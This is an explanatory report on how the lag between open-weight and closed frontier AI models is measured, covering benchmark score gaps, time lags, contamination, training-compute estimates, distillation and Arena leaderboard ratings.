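# How far open-weight AI models lag behind the closed frontier, and how the lag is measured

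## What the lag is and how it can be measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted in training and that determine how it answers a question. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. The strongest models have consistently been closed. Open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, reach the same level some months later, and this delay is the lag.

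Estimates of the lag differ considerably. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's own estimates, which range from about three to seven months depending on the test and the date. The estimate on its main index was four months in May 2026. That same spring, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that one leading open-weight model was about eight months behind. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests, and some comes from choices made before testing about what to count and on which date.

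"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it as requiring the complete weights, a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it, but not the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers commonly withhold that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

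### Who needs the number

Buyers have the most obvious reason to care about the lag. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, pay only for the computing, and know that no provider will change or withdraw it. It has to weigh those advantages against whatever closed models do better. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price.

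The lag is how much warning defenders against misuse get, and they would need quite different plans for a lag of four months than for one of ten. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who protect computer systems can use today's best closed models to prepare before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

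Governments use the lag as a measure of both risk and rivalry. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind and treated this as a change in the risks. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The lag also bears on which models a government vets, because exempting open-weight models is easier to defend if they are a year behind than if they are a few months behind. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described a voluntary review of advanced models that would leave out open ones. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them.

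### Score gap and lag

Nearly all the estimates start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or real software faults to repair, with a rule for scoring the answers. The frontier on a given date is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by then. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, uses nearly the same rule, taking the highest-scoring model "publicly or commercially available" on the day. A frontier defined this way stays flat until somebody releases a better model, then jumps.

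Write C(t) for the best score of any closed model up to date t, and O(t) for the best score of any open-weight model. The score gap is a number of points:

score gap = C(t) − O(t)

The lag is a length of time. Let T be the first date on which C reached the level O(t), the level where the best open-weight model stands now. Then:

lag = t − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), applies this formula on the day each open-weight model comes out. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores from 0 to 100. The closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, so the score gap was 9 points. Neither the lag nor the gap can be calculated from the other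 without the history of closed scores in between.

An invented example shows how much room the definition leaves. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in July, and a third scores 120 in December. Also in December, the best open-weight model scores 108. The score gap is 12 points. The lag depends on what to do about the fact that no closed model ever scored exactly 108:

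| How the lag is counted (invented figures) | Closed frontier reached that level in | Lag in December |
|---|---|---|
| To the next closed model above, at 110 | July | 5 months |
| To the next closed model below, at 100 | January | 11 months |
| By interpolation, to a notional 108 | late May | about 6 months |

The formula above gives the first row, which understates the lag because it treats the open-weight model's 108 as if it had reached July's 110. The second row overstates the lag because it treats 108 as if it were 100. Interpolation assumes that closed models improved evenly between January and July, so that they passed 108 four-fifths of the way through. This gives a date in May, which is used only to calculate the lag, since no one released a model that month.

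The low and high counts differ by the time between two closed releases, which is six months here. Real releases come closer together. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured the lag for Kimi K3, the open-weight flagship that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, as 4.4 months counting from the closed model above it and 5.3 months from the one below. The analyst also fitted a smooth line through each side's record scores and measured the time between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. A fitted line depends less on any one release date, but it also smooths away a real break in the trend, and people were arguing about whether Kimi K3 was such a break.

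The table doesn't use December's closed score of 120. If that model had scored 150, the score gap would have been 42 points, but the lag would still have been 5, 11 or 6 months. A lag can therefore hold steady or even shrink while open-weight models fall further behind in capability, if closed models are improving faster than before. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3*, granting that the new model was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

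### Looking back and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. In the example, nobody knows in December when an open-weight model will score 120. If an open-weight model eventually matches a closed one exactly, the time between the two releases is both the forward-looking lag on the day of the closed release and the backward-looking lag on the day of the open one.

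Until then the forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and the pace of research. scaling01 extended the fitted line for Chinese models until it reached the estimated score of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The line reached that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range from under 9 months to more than 14. The starting date matters here too, because the remaining wait was a little under eight months from mid-July, when the forecast appeared. Anyone who wants to know how long a current closed capability will stay closed needs the forward-looking lag, but most published estimates are backward-looking because those can be checked.

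### The date of measurement

A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, because O(t) and T stay fixed while t advances. When a better model comes out, T jumps forward and the lag drops, so a plot of the lag over time looks like the teeth of a saw.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models across years. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. On December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Neither model had changed. The score gap on December 3 was 31 points, 368 against 337.

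So the lag is lowest on the day of a release, and an estimate made that day will be lower than an average over every day in a period, even with the same models and scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new open-weight leader arrives three months behind and keeps its place for four months. Its lag is three months on release day and nearly seven just before the next release, with an average of five over the whole period. All three figures are correct answers to "how far behind are open-weight models?", and it is seldom clear from a headline which one is meant.

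The lag also depends on which release date is used. Axios reported that Kimi K3 launched on July 16, 2026, with the weights due on July 27. Using the launch date makes the lag eleven days shorter than using the date for the weights.

### When scores rise and ability does not

The formula uses scores without adjustment, but two things can inflate them. The first is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is often unintentional, because published benchmark questions spread across the web and developers collect them along with everything else. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, so it introduces a translation benchmark with a private test set. Keeping the questions private helps, though *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that they can still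 get in indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output.

Contamination can raise benchmark scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of one small open-weight model. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% over six benchmarks. Replacing a third of those examples with repeated copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, eighty times as many, gave 61.2%. This contamination was deliberate and heavy, so stray copies of a test in a huge training set would presumably raise scores less.

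A developer can target a benchmark by training a model on tasks that resemble it, even if none of the test questions have leaked. The model's score on that benchmark then rises more than its general ability does. Because the model does get better at that kind of task, targeting is harder to detect and object to than training on leaked questions.

Either one can shorten the measured lag without changing the real one. If 8 of the open-weight model's 108 points in the invented example came from leaked questions, its real level is 100, which closed models reached in January. The real lag is then 11 months, but the measured lag is 5. Closed models can have inflated scores too, which lengthens the measured lag because the closed frontier seems to have passed each level earlier than it did. Whether the measured lag ends up too short or too long depends on which side's scores are inflated more.

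Epoch AI observes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and suggests that open-weight developers may optimise harder for public ones. Z.ai, for example, placed its open-weight model GLM-5.2 between two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testers at CAISI, reports that it scored 75% on a public software benchmark, close to the 79% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6. On an unpublished software test that CAISI had written itself, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The public scores alone would have made the two models look nearly equal. The two tests set different kinds of work, however, so leaked questions and optimising for public benchmarks may not explain the whole difference.

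### Unreleased models and national flags

Outsiders can only test models that developers release, which limits every method that measures the lag by comparing models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement on April 7, according to scaling01. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and gives this as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low. Release can also be partial. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether a model that only a few dozen firms can use belongs to the public frontier is unclear, and the answer can change the measured lag by weeks. Unreleased models hardly matter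 to buyers, who cannot buy them, but they matter a great deal to a government that wants to know what the leading laboratories can already do. For that purpose, the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

The other limit is that comparisons of open and closed models are often comparisons of Chinese and American ones. CAISI's eight months is the gap between the best publicly released American models and the best Chinese ones. CAISI compares the two countries because, according to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, the government's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it must also assess international competition. The press does the same. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* presented Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models as one between China and the US.

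The open-weight lag and China's lag behind the United States are different quantities, though they are about the same while the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed model is American. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as a service, without publishing the weights, and some American companies do publish weights. On December 3, 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, compared with 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, China's lag could shrink while the open-weight lag kept growing by a day each day.

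## Training compute: how much less open-weight models are trained with

Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do. Researchers can also compare models by what went into making them, most often training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally meant a better model, and a developer can't inflate the count by training on leaked benchmark questions.

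Epoch AI's November 2024 report, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, compared open and closed models on both benchmark performance and training compute. According to TIME, Epoch looked at hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and concluded that the best open models were about a year behind. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the lag ranged from about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

TIME's example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched OpenAI's closed model GPT-4. Meta released it in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4. The lag is the same when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and *LLaMa* (Matuschak, 2024) records 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly twice as much.

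Training compute has since stopped tracking capability. By early 2026 the best open-weight models were trained with less than a sixth of Llama's compute and were far more capable.

### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

For a language model, the usual estimate is one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

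Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token. Many large models send each token through only a small part of the network, a design called mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, but only 22 billion are active, so counting them all would make the estimate of its training compute nearly eleven times too high.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

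6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI calculated the training compute of DBRX, an earlier open-weight model, in the same way. DBRX has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and developers often publish the number of training tokens too. For most closed models, outsiders have neither number, though they can guess a model's size from clues such as how fast it runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates around 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but even if those estimates are correct, the number of training tokens is still unknown.

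Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1 and calls the figure a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after that. Estimates for newer closed models are often speculative or missing. In its table of models, which runs to May 2026, Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative and gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any estimate of the current compute gap therefore compares a fairly solid number for the open-weight model with a very weak one for the closed model.

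### Why raw compute misleads

The same table lists each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the group fits to many benchmarks. Llama's score of 128 is from Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
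| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with slightly more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 but was trained with about 86 times as much compute, if the speculative figure is right.

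The lag formula gives an implausible answer when applied to training compute. It would put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at least 34 months behind, because a closed model had already used more compute in March 2023. But GPT-5, which scored only two points higher, had been out for less than six months when Kimi K2.5 was released.

Most of the discrepancy comes from algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Its speed is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The ratio of two models' training FLOP is therefore a poor measure of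 their relative abilities unless it is adjusted for these differences in efficiency.

### From a score gap to a compute-equivalent gap

A compute-equivalent gap is how many times more compute the weaker model's developer would need, using its own methods, to match the stronger model. The estimate starts from the difference in the models' scores, so it doesn't require knowing how much compute the stronger model's developer used.

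What it does require is a rule for how scores rise with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a straight line:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. Logarithms are base 10, so k is the number of points the score gains when compute increases tenfold. The constant b represents efficiency. A developer with better methods has a higher b and gets a higher score from the same compute.

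The paper estimates k by comparing models within families that share a training recipe, so that differences in score come mainly from compute. It then calculates b for each model and takes the rise in b over time as the rate of algorithmic progress.

If the weaker developer keeps its methods, its k and b stay put and only F can change. To gain ΔC points it has to increase log F by ΔC/k, which means multiplying its compute by:

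compute-equivalent gap = 10^(ΔC / k)

Epoch AI put the average score gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 8 ECI points for the first months of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times more compute adds 10 points. The compute-equivalent gap is then a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6. If ten times more compute adds only 5 points, the factor is about 40, and if it adds 20 points, the factor is about 2.5. Halving the number of points added by ten times more compute squares the factor, so a modest error in that number matters more than an error of a point or two in the scores.

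The compute multiple needed to close a score gap can be much smaller than the raw compute ratio. By Epoch AI's speculative figure, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, but it scored only 1.8 points higher, and the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap. With the same invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, Moonshot would have needed only 1.5 times its actual compute to match GPT-5.

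That leaves a factor of more than 7 to explain. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 almost six months after GPT-5, and at the rates of algorithmic progress cited above, those months would account for a factor of between 1.7 and 7. Any remainder might come from Moonshot's skill, training on the outputs of other companies' models, benchmark scores that overstate Kimi K2.5's ability, or a wrong estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

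The straight line is an assumption, because some inventions save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. Ho names the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as one example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained older and newer designs at several scales to test how common such inventions are. It also analyses mathematically a change in how developers split compute between model size and training data, and classifies that change as scale-dependent too. If such effects are large, a developer with ten times the compute gains more from the same published idea, and no single efficiency factor holds at every scale.

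The gap in benchmark scores can also shrink while the gap in training compute grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers "meek" models, whose developers keep spending the same amount on training while spending at the frontier grows exponentially. Meek models still improve because hardware and methods improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the 2025 paper as showing that meek and frontier models converge in the long run on common measures, including benchmarks where progress flattens out near the top. A shrinking score gap on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that the compute gap is shrinking. The 2025 paper also examined real models, using parameter counts as a very rough proxy for compute, and tentatively found that the performance difference had so far stayed constant or grown.

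### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The term now also covers training on the teacher's finished text, which is all that outsiders can get from most closed models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way.

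Distillation makes the calculated compute-equivalent gap too small, because F counts the student's training but not the teacher's. A distilled model therefore looks more efficient than its developer's own methods would have made it. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves distilled models out of its main analysis. Excluding them is harder when comparing open and closed developers, because outsiders often can't tell how much an open-weight model relied on distillation from a closed one.

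*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model, scored 86% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The far larger Qwen3-235B scored 85.7% and, according to the paper, took nearly 60,000 times more compute to train.

The 60,000-fold ratio can't include all the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B was trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one 60,000th of that is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer than 2 billion tokens. So the small model's count seems to cover only the distillation itself, and not its earlier training. It also leaves out the 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train its teacher, which would by itself eliminate nearly all of the saving. One teacher can be used for many students, though, and a developer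 that distils someone else's model doesn't have to train the teacher at all. That developer does save compute, but only if a stronger model is available.

How much compute distillation saves also depends on the test. Ho compares DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the distilled model scored 92.8% and R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the distilled model scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. An estimate from the MATH scores would give a saving of a factor of a hundred or more, while an estimate from the GPQA scores would give a factor of several.

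Ho tentatively estimates that distillation also cuts training compute several-fold for a broad range of abilities. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Ho treats that factor of six as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

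### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The formula that estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens was made for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Generating these attempts takes compute that a count of pre-training tokens doesn't include.

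DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI's figure for R1 is about a fifth higher than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above for V3, and the further training presumably accounts for most of the difference. Other companies quickly increased the compute they used after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at that rate for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Estimates based on pre-training alone therefore leave out more compute than they used to, and probably leave out the most at companies with the most compute to spare.

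Reinforcement learning also changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training. A slope fitted to older models, which differed mainly in how much pre-training they had, may not apply to a reasoning model. Through distillation, a student model can learn some of its teacher's reasoning without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Ho doubts that this is enough for broad reasoning ability, and expects developers with less compute to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

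### How large the compute gap is now

Recent estimates of the gap are mostly around a factor of ten. Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Those totals include more than the cost of training the final models, and most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments. Epoch AI's figures imply that o1 was trained with 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 with 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but both ratios depend on speculative numbers for the closed model.

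The gap in data center capacity is at least as large. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. This is only loose evidence of how much compute open-weight developers have for training, because it compares one Chinese site with one American site, and developers can rent chips elsewhere.

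Ho finds that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier has grown, though not dramatically, while the lag in capability has stayed roughly constant. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that it is surprising the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). He estimates that the lag is holding steady at about six months.

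Some simple arithmetic shows how surprising this should be. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that open and closed developers have equally good methods at any given time and differ only in how much compute they have. Then:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor of the frontier's effective compute)

A steady lag is expected if both the compute ratio and the growth rate of effective compute are constant. With a tenfold ratio, a six-month lag implies that effective compute at the frontier grows a hundredfold each year. That is high but within the published range, since algorithmic progress alone might contribute a factor of up to 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag would require thousandfold growth each year, but even 60-fold algorithmic progress combined with a tenfold annual increase in compute would give only 600-fold growth.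 If the four-month estimate is right, either the compute ratio is smaller than ten or open-weight developers have some other source of capability.

Ho considers three ways developers with less compute might keep up. They might invent better methods, but Ho thinks developers with more compute are more likely to find the next big improvement, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Followers also copy the leaders' methods, and several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and a follower that learns of a new method still has to spend months on a training run. Only distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, clearly favours followers, because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses that distillation narrows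 a tenfold gap by several times but doesn't close it.

The *"Secret Sauce"* paper supports a similar view. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in compute. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities. This would let an open-weight developer with a tenth of the frontier developers' compute follow closely for years without taking the lead.

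Another explanation, from Lambert's list of bets, is that the compute advantage has widened closed models' real lead in ways that benchmark scores don't show. Like Epoch AI, Lambert suspects that open-weight developers work harder on benchmarks, and also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores.

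## Votes between chatbots: the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now Arena, a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard.

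Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so developers have no fixed list of questions to train on. This makes it an attractive check on benchmark scores. But a vote only records which answer someone preferred, and people don't always prefer the more accurate one.

In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. The site chooses which models to pair. It changes how often it shows each one as models are added and removed, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

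### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each model gets one number, R, for its strength. Leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. These ratings can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is rated above C.

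Only the difference between two ratings matters. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75 of the votes, or 57%. If A leads by 92 points, the power is about 0.59 and A should win 63%. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, as in chess.

Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game. It switched to Bradley-Terry to get better statistical estimates from a complete set of votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was.

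Each rating has a margin of error, which makes ranks less certain than they look. On Arena's text board of June 10, 2026, Moonshot's best model was rated 1,462, plus or minus 5. It ranked 31st, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 23rd to 43rd. Arena calculates this range by comparing the top of the model's interval with the bottom of every other model's, and then the bottom of its interval with the top of theirs.

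### The gap since 2023

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the rating gap between the best closed and open-weight models on several dates. The table adds a July figure from 0dev's *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI rankings*, a much less established source. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Date | Leading open-weight model | Points behind the closed leader | Closed leader's expected share of votes |
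|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 23 | 53% |

The February 2025 figure comes from Stanford HAI's comparison of American and Chinese models, but it also compares open and closed models because DeepSeek-R1 was open-weight and the American leader, OpenAI's o1, was closed. The July figure includes Kimi K3, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights.

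On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with a rating of 1,527. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, had 1,458, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models was at most 69 points. If Kimi K3, another open-weight model, still had its July rating of 1,485, the gap was no more than 42. The closed model would be expected to win 56% of votes with a 42-point lead and 60% with a 69-point lead. Open-weight models have fallen further behind on Arena since early 2025, though they remain much closer than in 2023.

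Stanford HAI also gives the gap as a percentage, 0.5% in August 2024 and 3.4% in March 2026. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the March figure is 3.3%. Both March figures describe the same 49-point gap. Dividing it by GLM-5's rating of 1,454 gives 3.4%, and dividing it by Claude Opus 4.6's rating of 1,503 gives 3.3%.

Neither percentage means much, because the scale, like Celsius, has no true zero. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, and calls this a "purely cosmetic transformation". If it didn't add the 1,000, the same votes would give the two models 503 and 454 points, putting the closed model 10.8% ahead. If it added 10,000 instead, the lead would be 0.5%.

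A rating, like a benchmark score, can be used to estimate a lag in months, but the estimate is imprecise when the top closed model's rating is barely rising. That rating rose 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026 and only 24 in the next eight months. At the later rate of three points a month, a five-point error in an open-weight model's rating changes its estimated lag by more than a month and a half.

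### What a small gap can show

A small gap in Arena scores means that visitors preferred each model's answers about equally often, on the prompts they chose to write. This is useful to someone building a general chatbot, but it isn't good evidence that the models are equally capable, because many prompts are too easy to reveal a difference.

Arena now has a separate board for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Suppose a closed model won every vote on those prompts and half of the others. It would win 52.75% of votes overall, and its lead on the main board would be only 19 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the expert prompts separate models more sharply.

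The top of the November board looks compressed in this way. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February, had 1,503 points. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released nine months later, had 1,502. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined in September and wasn't in the top fifteen. Perhaps developers have stopped tuning their best models for casual chat, or visitors can no longer see the difference between them. Either way, an open-weight model could rank near the top of this board and still be far behind on difficult work.

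Careless or mistaken votes also shrink the measured gap. If a fifth of visitors voted at random, a true lead of 92 points would show up as 73. Researchers disagree about how often voters get it wrong. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts, but the votes they studied were from 2023 and early 2024, when models' mistakes may have been easier to notice. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in selling expert evaluation instead, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it examined. It gives examples of visitors choosing confident, well-presented answers that were factually wrong.

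Visitors also have different preferences, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a single ranking averages over them as if they were the same. The models could rank in a different order for a company whose staff mostly write code in Korean.

Ratings also move when the opponents or the prompts change, even if the model doesn't. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one in ten private chats, which it had converted into blind comparisons. These prompts were longer and harder and involved more coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly, and had to correct for two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Such changes matter more for measuring a lag than for measuring a gap on one day, because a lag requires today's ratings to be comparable with ratings from months ago.

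### Style control

Visitors tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. To separate this from the content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry fit. With length alone, the calculation looks like this:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

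The fit estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' other results would predict, γ is positive, and a wordy model no longer gets credit for its length. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token gap large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but negligible between answers of 500 and 520. The full version also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

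Style control changed the rankings considerably. Two small closed models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, fell below most frontier models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and two closed Claude models rose, with Llama reaching third place on hard prompts. So the correction helps models with a plainer style, whether or not their weights are public.

Style control affects the history of the gap. In Stanford HAI's figures, which use it, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B came within 7 points of the closed frontier in August 2024. Without the correction, the gap that month would probably have been wider.

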